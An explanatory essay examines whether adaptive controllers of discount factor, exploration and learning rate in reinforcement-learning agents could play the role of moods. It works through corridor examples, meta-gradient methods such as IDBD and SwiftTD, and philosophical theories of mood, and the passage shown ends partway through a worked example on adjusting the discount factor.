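# Adaptive discount, exploration and learning-rate controllers in reinforcement learning as candidate artificial moods

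## What do discount, exploration and learning rate do in a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. After acting, it receives a number that measures how well it did, and it adjusts its later choices. How it does this depends on a few settings, which the literature calls hyperparameters or meta-parameters: how much distant rewards count, how often the agent tries something other than what looks best, and how far each new experience shifts its estimates. In most systems an engineer chooses these settings before training starts. In some, a second mechanism, called a controller, changes them while the agent learns. Changing one setting alters the agent's behavior in almost every situation, often slowly, and people describe the effects of moods in roughly the same way.

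A delivery robot stands at a junction in a corridor. If it turns left, its next step reaches a station worth 1 point. If it turns right, it reaches a station worth 10 points, but only on its thirty-first step. The robot's position is its state, a step in either direction is an action, and the points are the reward. An episode is one run from the junction to either station, after which the robot starts again at the junction. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually discounted, that follow a given moment.

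The robot cannot observe a return in advance, so it stores an estimate of it, V, for each square of the corridor. After every step it corrects the estimate for the square it has just left:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here r is the reward for the step, V′ is the estimate for the square the robot has reached, α (alpha) is the learning rate and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is what the step turned out to be worth, including estimated future reward, minus what the robot had expected. Suppose V is 2, V′ is 4, the step brings no reward, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, so V rises by 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, to 2.16. To choose between actions, many agents store a separate estimate, written Q, for each action in each state and correct it in much the same way.

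This rule lets the robot learn before an episode ends, but a distant reward is slow to affect the estimates for earlier squares. If all estimates start at zero, the first arrival at the far station changes only the estimate for the last square before it, from 0 to 1. The second trip changes the estimate for the square before that one by less than 0.1. The estimate at the junction does not change until the thirty-first trip.

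### The discount factor

The agent multiplies a reward's weight by γ for each step of delay. The left turn is worth 1 point at any discount because its reward arrives immediately. The right turn is worth 10 × γ³⁰, which depends heavily on γ.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Worth of 10 points after a delay of 30 steps | Worth of 10 points after a delay of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.42 | practically 0 |
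| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7.40 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 9.97 | 9.05 |

The two turns are worth the same at a γ of about 0.926. A robot with accurate estimates always goes left when γ is lower and right when it is higher, even though the corridor and the points are the same.

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). An agent that receives 1 point per step forever has a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the same total it would get from that many undiscounted steps. Rewards lose weight gradually, and one at the horizon still keeps about a third of its weight. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a discounted return is equivalent to an undiscounted one for an agent with a constant chance, 1 − γ, of dying at each step. At γ = 0.99, that agent lives for 100 steps on average. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, course material from the Okinawa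 Institute of Science and Technology, recommends setting γ to 1 − 1/n for a goal about n steps away.

Schweighofer and Doya give several reasons not to set γ as close to 1 as possible. A real agent has a limited lifetime and needs some of its rewards soon (a robot must recharge before its battery is flat). Long-range predictions are unreliable if the environment is very random or keeps changing. Value estimates also get harder to learn as the horizon grows. OIST adds a numerical problem. With a reward of about 1 per step and γ at 0.9999, each value is around 10,000, so a 1% error in the estimates is about 100, far larger than the reward the agent has just received.

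A short horizon can therefore help even on a long task. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers frequently get better results with discounts below 1 on problems that clearly require long-sightedness, especially early in learning. They cite work from 1997 that started the agent at γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, and raised γ in stages once learning had had some success. The danger is that γ stops too low. At γ = 0.9, our robot will learn quickly but settle on the wrong station.

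### Three ways to explore

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never find out that its estimate for another action is wrong. For example, if a robot finds the 1-point station on its first run, its estimates will favour going back there. Exploration means trying actions in order to learn from them. Three quite different settings are called exploration.

The crudest exploration setting is a probability, epsilon (ε), of ignoring the estimates and acting at random. Suppose the robot's estimates are 1.0 for left and 0.5 for right. With ε at 0.1, it picks at random on a tenth of its choices, and half of those picks are left, so it turns right one time in twenty. It would turn right just as often if the estimate for right were minus 50.

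Softmax selection takes the size of the gap into account by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. In the same example, the robot takes the worse-looking turn 38% of the time at a temperature of 1, less than 1% of the time at 0.1, and 49% of the time at 10. Many papers use the inverse, 1/τ, and write it β, which can be confusing because the literature on novelty uses β for something else.

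The designer can also add a bonus for novelty to the task's own reward, so that the agent learns from r + β × novelty, where β is the intrinsic reward weight. Epsilon and temperature act when the agent chooses an action, whereas β enters the reward prediction error and so changes what the agent estimates to be worth reaching. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the episode when picked up. With β at zero, the best policy is to take the shortest path to the coin. With a large β, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit all the other squares, for a task reward of zero. An observer might mistake this for clumsy searching, but the agent is competently pursuing the combined reward.

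The novelty bonus is useful when random actions almost never lead to a reward. Badia and colleagues point to Atari video games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, in which an agent may need hundreds of actions before it sees its first positive reward. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from until then.

### The learning rate

The learning rate, α, sets how far one error moves an estimate. OIST describes the estimate as a weighted average of past experience, in which older experience fades faster when α is larger; averaging over about N samples requires an α of about 1/N.

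Suppose a station gives 10 points or nothing with equal odds, and the robot's estimate already matches the true average of 5. With a learning rate α of 0.5, one reward of 10 raises the estimate to 7.5, and an empty visit after that lowers it to 3.75. With α at 0.01, the same first reward raises it only to 5.05. The small rate keeps the estimate closer to the true average while the station is open, but it adapts slowly when the station closes. If both estimates are at 5 when that happens, ten empty visits bring the fast learner's estimate close to zero, while the slow learner's is still 4.52, so it keeps visiting. Schweighofer and Doya similarly say that small rates make learning slow and large ones make it oscillate. Which fault is worse depends on how noisy the rewards are and how often the world changes, and the agent may know neither at the start.

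### State, weights and settings

Three kinds of thing can change in such an agent, and the comparison with moods goes wrong quickly if they run together.

The momentary state changes at every step. It includes the robot's position and, if the agent uses a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its own activity back into itself), whatever that activity carries over from earlier steps. The learned weights store the results of experience. They are the table of V in the corridor, or the connection strengths of a network in a larger system. They change a little with each update and persist across episodes. The settings control how the agent updates its weights and chooses its actions. Xu and colleagues write θ for the weights and η for the settings, and their update computes new weights from the current weights, a stretch of experience and the settings.

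Settings also have a broader scope than weights. A learned value in the corridor applies to one square (or, in a neural network, to squares the network represents similarly), whereas γ enters the update for every square. This breadth is much of why settings are candidates for moods. But a broad shift in behaviour does not prove that a setting has changed. OIST describes a 2018 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network on choice tasks with varying reward probabilities. After training, the network adapted to new probabilities with its weights fixed, because its internal activity tracked which option was yielding rewards. Someone watching only its choices could mistake this for a change in learning rate.

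Settings also differ in how quickly they take effect. A new ε or temperature affects the agent's next choice, but a new discount factor takes longer because the agent has to relearn the value estimates it formed under the old one. Xu and colleagues note that an accurate value function may become a poor one if γ changes from 0 to 1, so they give the network the current settings as an extra input, which lets it learn values suited to each.

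### Why engineers fixed the settings, and what that costs

Xu and colleagues describe the usual practice as choosing the discount by hand and holding it fixed throughout training. Engineers who did vary a setting mostly followed a schedule. Schweighofer and Doya give the typical one, in which the learning rate falls as the inverse of time and the inverse temperature rises linearly, so that the agent explores early and exploits later. This is sensible if the world stays the same, since a learning rate of 1/t makes the estimate a plain average of everything so far. The schedule fails in a changing world because it lowers the learning rate whether or not the agent's knowledge is still accurate. After a thousand visits, each new one shifts the estimate by only a thousandth of the error.

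The discount factor poses a further difficulty because it helps define the return used to judge it. If all rewards are positive, a larger γ gives a larger discounted return for the same behaviour, so an agent that scored each γ by the return computed with it would raise γ even if its behaviour did not improve. Any controller of γ therefore needs a performance measure that does not depend on the γ being judged.

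No single discount factor (γ) suits every task. In the Atari game *Skiing*, the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the total time, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so an early mistake doesn't affect the reward until much later. Badia and colleagues found that an earlier agent, R2D2, beat the human baseline on *Skiing* with γ fixed at 0.9999, but that using this value across the full set of 57 games made the agent very unstable and hurt its final scores.

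The evidence that the best value also changes during training is weaker. In *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) split training into phases and tried 128 combinations of settings in each, with five random seeds per combination. Every run after the first phase started from the best policy of the phase before. They tested three common algorithms, each on one task: DQN balancing a pole on a cart, PPO controlling a two-legged walker and SAC controlling a one-legged hopper. For DQN and PPO, the best region of learning rate and discount shifted between phases. For SAC, the best discounts stayed in one band, from about 0.984 upward. Because each algorithm had only one task, the difference could be due to either the algorithm or the task.

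*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found, by contrast, that PPO's performance varied rather smoothly with its settings across several environments, and that good configurations tended to pull ahead early and stay ahead. The paper concludes that ordinary tuning methods should therefore work, although many settings matter and they can interact. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one fixed value can beat other fixed values throughout training and still lose to a well-chosen sequence. But it weakens any claim that agents must adjust their settings as they go in order to learn well, so a controller has to outperform a carefully tuned constant to be worth using.

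### Emotion and mood

In everyday speech, an emotion is short and about something, such as fear of a dog or anger at a remark, while a mood lasts longer and is diffuse. Beedie, Terry and Lane (2005, *Distinctions between emotion and mood*) asked 106 people outside academia how the two differ and compared their answers with 65 academic contributions. The non-academics most often mentioned cause (65%), then duration (40%). In the academic contributions, duration was most common (62%), followed by intentionality (41%), which means being about something. These figures show how people distinguish emotion from mood, but they don't establish whether the distinction is correct.

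The two states can also turn into each other. *Affective Shifts*, a philosophical paper, gives the example of anxiety about an upcoming medical test that spreads into an anxious mood about "everything and nothing", and of general anxiety that narrows to one upcoming event.

A lowered discount factor is like a mood in that it persists and affects every corridor the robot enters, whereas a single reward prediction error is brief and concerns one step. But duration and breadth are not enough to make something a mood, since a thermostat setting also persists and affects the whole house. The question is whether a discount factor, exploration setting or learning rate that a controller adjusts in response to how things have been going does for an agent what a mood does for a person, or whether the same mathematics merely describes both.

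## What would a setting have to do to play the role of a mood?

A state's functional role is what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Injury, for example, causes pain, and pain leads a person to believe that something is wrong with her body, to want the pain to stop and to keep her weight off an injured ankle. A functionalist identifies pain with whatever state has those causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of.

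A setting plays the role of a mood only if the right sort of events change it and it then changes the right sort of things. Its formula alone can't show this. The same running-average formula can smooth the temperatures from a weather station or the price of a share, but different events move the two averages, and different things happen when they fall. Which events and effects are the right ones depends on what moods do, and there are several theories of that.

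### Moods as biases in how the mind works

In her doctoral dissertation, *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (2000), Laura Sizer identifies moods with biases in the mind's functional architecture, meaning basic processes such as memory and attention, as distinct from the particular beliefs and desires they handle. A computer's disk is similarly distinct from the files on it. If a fault slows the disk, every file opens slowly, whatever it contains, and the fault is not about any of them.

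Sizer writes, "Moods affect how we think, not what in particular we think about." Suppose a mood makes unpleasant memories easier for a person to retrieve. She remembers a bad week when she thinks about her job, and lost luggage when she thinks about a holiday. She becomes more pessimistic about both, and about whatever she thinks of next, although only retrieval has changed.

This also explains why moods seem to lack an object. Fear of a dog represents the dog as dangerous, but a bias in retrieval represents nothing, so it has no object. Sizer adds that moods are "cognitively impenetrable", a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. It means roughly that beliefs and goals do not change moods the way evidence changes a conclusion. An apparent counterexample is a depressed person who goes back over her day, decides that it went better than she had thought, and cheers up. Cassaghi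 (2022), in *I Don't Feel like That!*, replies that the new belief may have set off the change automatically, without her reasoning her way into a better mood.

Sizer's theory fits experiments on memory, attention, problem-solving and categorization. Cassaghi reviewed that literature and reports that positive moods tend to go with creative thoughts, unusual associations and attention to a wider range of information, and with less attention to detail. The theory fits less easily with evidence, cited by Price (2006) in *Affect Without Object*, that people notice and recall information that matches their mood. Sizer holds that moods work independently of what a thought is about, but a process that favours unpleasant memories has to respond to something in them. Perhaps each memory carries a mark of how pleasant it was, which retrieval can use while ignoring the rest of the content, but that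 is an extra assumption.

### Lormand and Griffiths

Eric Lormand denied that moods represent anything before Sizer did, and Price sets out two arguments he gave in 1985. One is that emotions typically have objects and moods do not. The other concerns how people explain behaviour. In Price's example, Annie comes home irritable and snaps at her colleague Bill when he phones about a problem at work. Saying "She was angry with him for calling her at home" gives Annie's reason for snapping, whereas saying "She was in an irritable mood" only cites the familiar regularity that irritable people snap.

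Price finds neither argument decisive. The judgement that it is raining has content, although it isn't about any particular thing. And if Annie agrees to give Bill a pay rise because she has just noticed a large spider coming towards her, her perception of the spider represents something, even though it explains her decision without being a reason for it.

Cassaghi defends Lormand's conclusion with a different case, in which Benny runs out of a room. "Because she feared" is an incomplete explanation unless we add what she feared, but "because she was anxious" is complete. Some philosophers reply that anxiety represents Benny's whole environment as dangerous. Cassaghi answers that her running out would then make no sense, since the corridor she runs into is also part of that environment.

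*The Case Against Representationalism About Moods* (Kind, 2013) reports that Paul Griffiths separates moods from emotions by treating moods as higher-order functional states. An ordinary functional state links causes to effects, as anger links an insult to a retort. A higher-order state changes those links, so that a remark someone would normally ignore now makes them angry. Cassaghi groups Griffiths, Lormand and Sizer as functionalists, but Sizer argued against Griffiths's version. She held that moods change particular processes, such as memory, whereas he described a change in the mind's whole pattern of causes and effects. Both descriptions fit a discount factor better than they fit a learned value.

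Grzankowski and Textor (2022), in *Moods*, reach a similar position without any theory of cognitive architecture. They hold that a mood is a temporary disposition, mainly to have certain emotions. Superglue sticks to nearly everything, but nobody thinks it represents what it sticks to. Likewise, John, who has drunk a lot of champagne, is disposed to find almost anything funny, and his mood need not be about everything to affect how he reacts to everything.

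### Moods as expectations

Clark, Watson and Friston (2018), in *What is mood?*, propose an account of what moods represent. They start from a theory that the brain constantly predicts its input, revises its predictions when they are wrong, and estimates how far to trust each one, a quantity called precision. A forecaster who predicts 15 degrees, give or take one, makes a more precise forecast than one who says 15, give or take eight. On this theory, emotions reflect how precisely a person can predict what her actions will do to her bodily state. Positive emotions go with rising precision and a sense of control, while negative emotions go with falling precision and a sense of helplessness.

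Precision varies, so the brain also needs an expectation of its usual level. The forecaster has one too, since she knows how reliable April forecasts tend to be before she looks at today's charts. Such an expectation about a lower-level quantity is called a hyperprior. Clark and colleagues propose that a mood is a hyperprior on emotional precision and encodes its long-term average.

The hyperprior has two parts, the precision the brain expects (μ) and its confidence in that expectation (τ). In depression, on this account, μ is low and τ is high, so the brain is certain that the world is unpredictable and beyond its control. In mania both are high. Anxiety combines a low μ with a low τ, so the person keeps trying and failing to resolve the uncertainty. A high τ also explains why depression is so hard to shift, because good news does little to change a confident expectation.

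The proposal is theoretical and is supported mostly by earlier findings on mood disorders that fit it. Clark and colleagues suggest testing it more directly by inducing prediction errors in people to see whether their moods change.

The disagreement with Sizer may be smaller than it looks. Clark and colleagues suggest that the brain stores the hyperprior as the set-point of its neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin that govern how strongly cells respond to error signals. A set-point that amplifies or dampens many kinds of error signal is also a good example of a bias in the architecture. Whether it represents anything depends on what one requires of a representation, and Price requires so little that even the signal that triggers a blink has content. On her view, a state has content if the mechanism behind it has the function of producing a response to some condition and the state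 normally carries the information that the condition holds.

Price regards moods as states of vigilance. Fear helps a person deal with a present threat, while a fearful mood prepares her for surroundings where threats are likely. Grzankowski and Textor object that nostalgia concerns the past and does not prepare a person for anything. *The puzzle of mood rationality* (2024) defends an intermediate position, that moods are representational but not intentional. Since the dispute is open, it would be a mistake to require either that a mood-like setting represent something or that it represent nothing. The six conditions below concern only causes and effects.

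### Six conditions

No theorist mentioned here proposes all six. They are a synthesis, and most of these writers would drop at least one.

Breadth means that the state affects many tasks and many contents. The condition comes from Sizer, and Cassaghi finds the same idea, called "pervasivity", in Lormand and several later writers. Craig DeLancey (2006) would not accept breadth as a mark of moods. In *Basic moods*, he argues that basic emotions have, or can appear to have, the features that other theorists explain as global changes in the mind, so some moods may simply be emotions.

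Duration means that the state outlasts its causes but comes and goes within a lifetime. Outlasting the cause is a common criterion in psychology. De Cruz (2023), in *In the Mood*, describes a mother who takes her child to school in the days after a school shooting elsewhere in the country. Her fear fades, but a vague dread lasts much longer. The requirement that the state come and go is from Grzankowski and Textor, who call moods temporary. Kind doubts that duration can define a mood, since an unexpected kindness may end a gloomy mood soon after it starts, and someone with mild claustrophobia may be terrified for a whole morning in a stuck lift. The lift is a weaker counterexample to the condition as worded here, because the terror lasts only as long as its cause. The short-lived gloom shows that moods typically outlast their causes but don't have to.

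The condition on cause requires the state to depend on how well things have been going. It comes from Clark and colleagues, who hold that mood tracks the long-term average of emotional ups and downs. A summary of recent reward would be a simpler version of that average. Many philosophers would find the condition too narrow. Grzankowski and Textor allow that champagne or a restless night can produce a mood. In *Mood as More Than a Monitor of Energy*, McGuire discusses Muk Wong's theory that mood tracks a person's energy relative to what the environment demands. She objects that a single scale cannot explain why one event makes people anxious, another irritable and a third contented. She suggests adding dimensions from theories of emotion, such as whether events suit a person's goals and whether the person can control or cope with them. Her objection would also apply to a mood computed from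 a single average of how things have gone.

Coordination requires several settings to shift together. This requirement comes from *Overarching States of Mind* (Herz, Baror and Bar, 2020), which argues that perception, attention, thought, openness to exploration and mood all move between a broad and a narrow pole. At the broad end, a person takes in the whole scene, explores, feels good and may connect "bed" with "stars". At the narrow end, they focus on details, rely on what they know, feel bad and connect "bed" with "pillow". Under threat, for instance, people tend to carry out plans they already have and miss relevant information at the edge of their attention.

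Herz and colleagues draw this evidence largely from studies that each link only a few of the five dimensions, and they leave a direct test of the whole pattern to future work. They also treat mood as one of the dimensions, so in their scheme greater exploration accompanies a good mood but is not itself a good mood.

The theories also don't agree on the direction of the shift. Herz and colleagues link negative mood to a stronger influence of prior expectations on perception. Clark and colleagues claim that in low mood the brain becomes less able to damp down signals from the body. Both could be right, since the first claim is mainly about perceiving the outside world and the second is about the body. But an engineer could not learn from this literature which settings to raise in a bad mood and which to lower. Grzankowski and Textor would not require coordination at all. In their view, changes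 in attention and judgement follow from a disposition to have certain emotions.

Carry-over means that a mood raised by one matter affects unrelated ones. Annie was irritable before Bill rang, and as Price notes, irritable people become angry much more easily than usual. De Cruz reports that a chore can look insurmountable in a negative mood and quite feasible in a positive one. She favours the hypothesis that people treat their current feelings as information about whatever they are judging, which would explain how a feeling caused by one thing affects judgements about another. Carry-over is a stricter test than breadth, because a state could affect every part of a task and still lack carry-over if a fresh one arose for each new task.

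The last condition is feedback, in which altered processing changes later experience and so the mood. Cassaghi's functional definition includes this loop, since it identifies a mood by the emotions, beliefs and thoughts that it causes and that cause it. If Annie's snapping makes Bill curt, she has something new to be irritable about. Clark and colleagues describe a similar loop in depression, where a person who expects her actions to go badly stops doing things that might have helped. A loop can also be stabilizing. McGuire reports Wong's view that the function of mood is to keep a person's energy in balance with demands. Grzankowski and Textor would reject feedback as a requirement, since John could sit in a dark room where nothing strikes him as funny and still be in his champagne mood.

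### Emotions, traits, habits and tiredness

The conditions are useful only if they separate moods from other states that also shape behaviour. No single one does all of that work.

| Condition | Emotion | Personality trait | Habit | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Centres on its object | As broad as a mood | Belongs to one kind of situation | As broad as a mood |
| Duration | Usually fades with its cause | Lasts for years | Can last for years | Lasts until the person rests |
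| Cause | A particular event or thought | Temperament and upbringing | Repetition | Exertion or lost sleep |
| Coordination | Many changes, aimed at one matter | Stable tendencies that do not shift together | One response | Several abilities decline together |
| Carry-over | Weak, unless it turns into a mood | No single episode to carry over | Little outside its usual situation | As strong as a mood's |
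| Feedback | Usually brief | Very slow | Strengthens one response | Tired people make mistakes, which make more work |

Moods differ from emotions most clearly in what the person does next. Price points out that anger gives Annie a motive to confront Bill, whereas irritability gives her no particular goal and only makes anger more likely. This difference in breadth and carry-over holds even when an emotion lasts all day.

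Grzankowski and Textor acknowledge that traits are harder to separate from moods on the dispositional view. Tony, who has a spiteful character, is as ready to be angry at anything as someone in an angry mood. They expect the difference to lie in how the state arises, since people can snap in and out of a mood but not out of a spiteful character. Hot chocolate can cure a grumpy mood, whereas Ebenezer Scrooge needed an experience that changed how he saw the world. Herz and colleagues add that traits and temporary states work together, so a very open person still explores more when happy than when depressed. Moods and traits therefore differ mainly in duration and cause, and by both tests a discount factor that an engineer fixes for the whole of training looks more like a trait.

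Habits are too narrow to play the role of a mood. Leaving home prompts someone to check the stove, but this habit has no effect on how she plays chess. Long-standing attitudes to a particular thing, which Grzankowski and Textor call sentiments, are similarly narrow. A person with anti-French sentiments tends to dislike any French thing she comes across, but the sentiment doesn't affect her view of Italian things, whereas an irritable person may dislike both.

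Tiredness comes closest to meeting all six conditions. It affects nearly everything a person does, lasts for hours, lowers several abilities together and carries over from a run to a crossword. Only the condition on cause clearly separates it from mood. Two climbers may come down from a mountain equally exhausted, but their moods will probably differ if one reached the summit and the other turned back just below it. Tiredness can also cause a mood. Grzankowski and Textor describe someone who wakes in a foul mood after a bad night and reminds herself that nothing is wrong and she is just very tired. But if Wong is right that moods track energy relative to demands, mood and tiredness are much harder to distinguish. The condition on cause is the one philosophers are most likely to dispute, but a setting that meets only the other five might be closer to tiredness than to mood.

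Some theorists would add two further requirements, valence and feeling. Herz and colleagues place mood on a scale from negative to positive, but none of the six conditions requires a state to be positive or negative. Christine Tappolet, a philosopher quoted by Grzankowski and Textor, objects to theories that treat moods as dispositions, arguing that a mood feels a certain way and a mere disposition does not. Grzankowski and Textor reply that having the relevant disposition may itself feel a certain way. Cassaghi holds that moods have no feeling of their own, and that people mistake the feelings of the emotions a mood produces for the feeling of the mood itself.

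## How can an agent adjust its own learning rate and discount by gradient?

An agent can use later rewards to judge an earlier update. Suppose our robot raises its estimate for a station. If the next reward is still far above the new estimate, the update was probably too small, and if it is far below, the update was probably too large. The agent can use this feedback to correct its learning rate as it goes, and it can correct its discount factor in a similar way. To do this, it computes a meta-gradient, the derivative of later performance with respect to a setting used in an earlier update. The sign of the meta-gradient shows whether a slightly higher setting would have improved or worsened the later result, and its size shows by how much.

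### Testing each update on the next example

Statisticians often fit a model to part of their data and check it against the rest, a method called cross-validation. Xu and colleagues credit Richard Sutton with introducing an online version in 1992, in an algorithm called IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta). The learner uses each new example first to test what it learned from the earlier ones, and then to learn more.

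Sutton designed IDBD for linear predictors, which multiply each input x by a weight w and add up the results. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, set out the algorithm in full. The learner makes a prediction, computes the error δ (the target minus the prediction), and then carries out three steps for each weight:

ln α ← ln α + κδxh

w ← w + αδx

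h ← h(1 − αx²)⁺ + αδx

The second line is the ordinary update. The third maintains h, a fading sum of recent changes to the weight (the raised plus means that a negative bracket counts as zero). This sum approximates how much higher the weight would be if the learning rate had been slightly higher. The first line uses h and the new error to adjust α. If h is positive and the new error would raise the weight further, a higher rate would have reduced the error, so α goes up. If h is positive but the new error would lower the weight, the recent changes went too far, so α goes down. The constant κ, called the meta-step, sets how fast α changes. Because the algorithm adjusts the logarithm of α, the rate always stays above zero and changes by a percentage at each step.

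For example, the robot's estimate for a station might be 5, with a single input that always equals 1, so that w is the estimate. Here α starts at 0.1 and h at zero, and κ is 0.01. On the first visit the robot receives a reward of 10, so the error is 5. Since h is zero, α doesn't change. The estimate rises to 5.5 and h becomes 0.5.

If the second visit also gives a reward of 10, the error is 4.5, ln α rises by 0.01 × 4.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225, and α rises to 0.1023. If the second visit gives no reward, the error is −5.5, ln α falls by 0.0275, and α falls to 0.0973.

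| Visit | Error if the station pays 10, 10, 10 | α | Error if it pays 10, 0, 10 | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1000 | 5 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.1023 | −5.5 | 0.0973 |
| 3 | 4.04 | 0.1061 | 5.04 | 0.0969 |

With steady rewards, h grows and α rises faster. When rewards alternate, the changes to the weight nearly cancel, so h stays close to zero and α hardly changes on the third visit.

Two disappointments in a row would raise α as much as two windfalls, because δ and h would then both be negative and their product positive. The rate depends on whether successive errors have the same sign, regardless of which sign it is. That counts against treating the rate as a mood if a mood has to depend on how well things have been going.

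Degris and colleagues tested whether IDBD can find the best learning rate when that rate keeps changing. Their learner predicted a drifting quantity from noisy readings, and every 50,000 steps they redrew the speed of the drift. A formula gives the best rate for this problem, which is zero without drift, about 0.62 when the typical drift per step equals the typical noise, and about 0.91 when the drift is three times the noise. Over a million steps, IDBD followed the best rate closely. RMSProp, a widely used method that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, lowered the rate when it should have raised it, because faster drift caused larger errors and larger errors reduce RMSProp's rate.

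### A separate rate for each weight

The drifting-target learner had one weight and so one learning rate. In general, IDBD keeps a separate α and h for every weight, which accounts for much of its advantage.

In another test by Degris and colleagues, the learner predicted a target from 20 inputs. Fifteen were irrelevant, so their correct weights were always zero. The other five had weights of 1 or −1, and every 20 steps one of these changed sign. A good learner should ignore the 15 irrelevant inputs and keep adjusting the weights of the other five. IDBD learned low rates for the irrelevant inputs and high rates for the rest, and its error matched that of a learner whose rates the researchers had set knowing which inputs mattered. Adam, the standard optimizer in deep learning, did slightly worse than plain gradient descent with one fixed rate. Adam normalizes each weight's step by the size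 of its gradients, and since all 20 inputs varied equally and shared one error, it gave them all about the same rate.

An IDBD learner has a separate learning rate for each weight and no overall rate. It may change the weight for one input quickly while barely changing the weight for another. This is useful, but it makes each rate unlike a mood, which is supposed to affect many things at once.

IDBD has a practical weakness, which is that someone still has to choose the meta-step. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the changing weights from 0.1 to 10, the best meta-step shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best fixed rate for plain gradient descent stayed where it was. An engineer who adopts IDBD may therefore exchange one delicate number for another. A 2012 successor called Autostep tried to remove this sensitivity, but Degris and colleagues still describe practical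 step-size optimization in deep networks as an open research question. (They prefer "step size" to "learning rate", since a learner that takes large steps does not necessarily learn quickly.)

### Into reinforcement learning

IDBD needs the correct answer right after each prediction, but in reinforcement learning the agent predicts a return, whose rewards arrive over many later steps.

A setting called lambda (λ), between 0 and 1, controls how long an agent waits for those rewards. At λ = 0 the agent learns from the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, as in the corridor. At λ = 1 it learns from the rewards it collects up to the end of the episode. Values in between blend the two, and the agent keeps a fading record of recently active inputs so that a new reward can correct earlier predictions.

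In *SwiftTD*, Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024) gave the learning rates their own eligibility traces, so that a new error can also correct the rates that shaped earlier predictions. They found faults in two earlier extensions of IDBD. One derived the meta-gradient incorrectly. The other used the meta-gradient for λ = 0 even when the agent learned with a higher λ, which can keep the learning rates of useful inputs from rising.

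SwiftTD also limits how much of an error the agent can remove in one update. Meta-gradients occasionally push the learning rates so high that an update overshoots the target and makes the error larger. For example, if the agent predicted 0 and the target was 20, an update three times the size of the error would move the prediction to 60. SwiftTD scales such an update down to a chosen limit, by default half the error, which would move the prediction to 10 instead. It also lowers the rates of all the inputs that were active.

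Javed and colleagues tested SwiftTD on predicting rewards in Atari games played by already trained agents, so it never chose an action. The predictor was linear, with 112,916 inputs and as many learning rates, and each run lasted 216,000 steps, or two hours of play. Its error was no higher on any game than that of the same algorithm without the additions, and on some games it was about ten times lower. In *Pong*, it gave the most credit to the parts of the screen where the ball travelled. The comparison is reasonably fair because the researchers tuned both algorithms separately for every game, but it doesn't show whether SwiftTD needed that tuning.

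*Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) extended the method to an agent that chooses its own actions. Javed and Sutton tested it on a problem modelled on animal conditioning, in which one of two cues appears every 50 to 70 steps and the right response earns a reward a few steps later. The agent had up to 60,000 inputs, and all but the two cues were noise. Over 300,000 steps, it earned close to the best possible average reward for a wide range of meta-steps and starting rates, though it did worse with more noise inputs. The problem needed little exploration, and Javed and Sutton fixed the temperature at 0.1 and set γ by hand. They call for a more thorough evaluation on a wider range of problems.

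*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set the learning rate without a meta-gradient. The agent starts from the result it wants, such as an update that removes a tenth of the current error, and solves for the learning rate that will produce it. The same rate can change a neural network's output a lot in one situation and very little in another, depending on how sensitive the output is to the weights. The agent therefore divides the intended fraction by this sensitivity, measured as the squared length of the output's gradient. For an intended tenth, a sensitivity of 4 gives a rate of 0.025 and a sensitivity of 400 gives 0.00025. In the full algorithm, the agent also takes account of earlier states and rescales each weight. It learns from each experience once, as it arrives, and Sharifnassab and colleagues report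 that it often matches agents that store their experience and replay it.

This method sets the learning rate mostly from the network's sensitivity at that moment, so the rate may be quite different a step later. The lasting setting is the intended fraction, which an engineer chooses. IDBD's rates, by contrast, build up from a history of agreement or disagreement between errors. Two further papers extend IDBD's approach. *MetaOptimize* (2024) offers a framework for tuning step sizes along with other settings, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) combines IDBD with weight decay, which shrinks weights toward zero unless experience keeps restoring them.

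### Adjusting the discount factor

Xu and colleagues applied online cross-validation to γ in 2018. γ helps define the return that would normally measure the agent's performance, so they trained the agent with an adjustable γ and judged the result with a fixed reference discount, γ′.

First the agent makes an ordinary update. Its weights θ change by an amount f that depends on a stretch of experience τ, on the weights themselves and on the settings η, which here include γ:

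θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

Next it tests the new weights on a different stretch of experience, τ′. The test score J′ measures how wrong the new estimates are when the return uses γ′. Since γ′ is fixed, the adjustable γ can affect the score only by having changed the weights. The chain rule of calculus then gives the meta-gradient as a product of two simpler derivatives:

dJ′/dη = ∂J′/∂θ′ × dθ′/dη

The gradient is the product of the effect of the weights on the test score and the effect of the settings on the weights. The agent moves the discount γ a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

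Suppose the robot's estimate for a square is V = 0. The robot steps from there to a square whose estimate is V′ = 10 and receives no reward. With γ at 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.9. The derivative of this new estimate with respect to γ is αV′ = 0.1 × 10 = 1, so a slightly higher γ would have raised the new estimate by the same amount.

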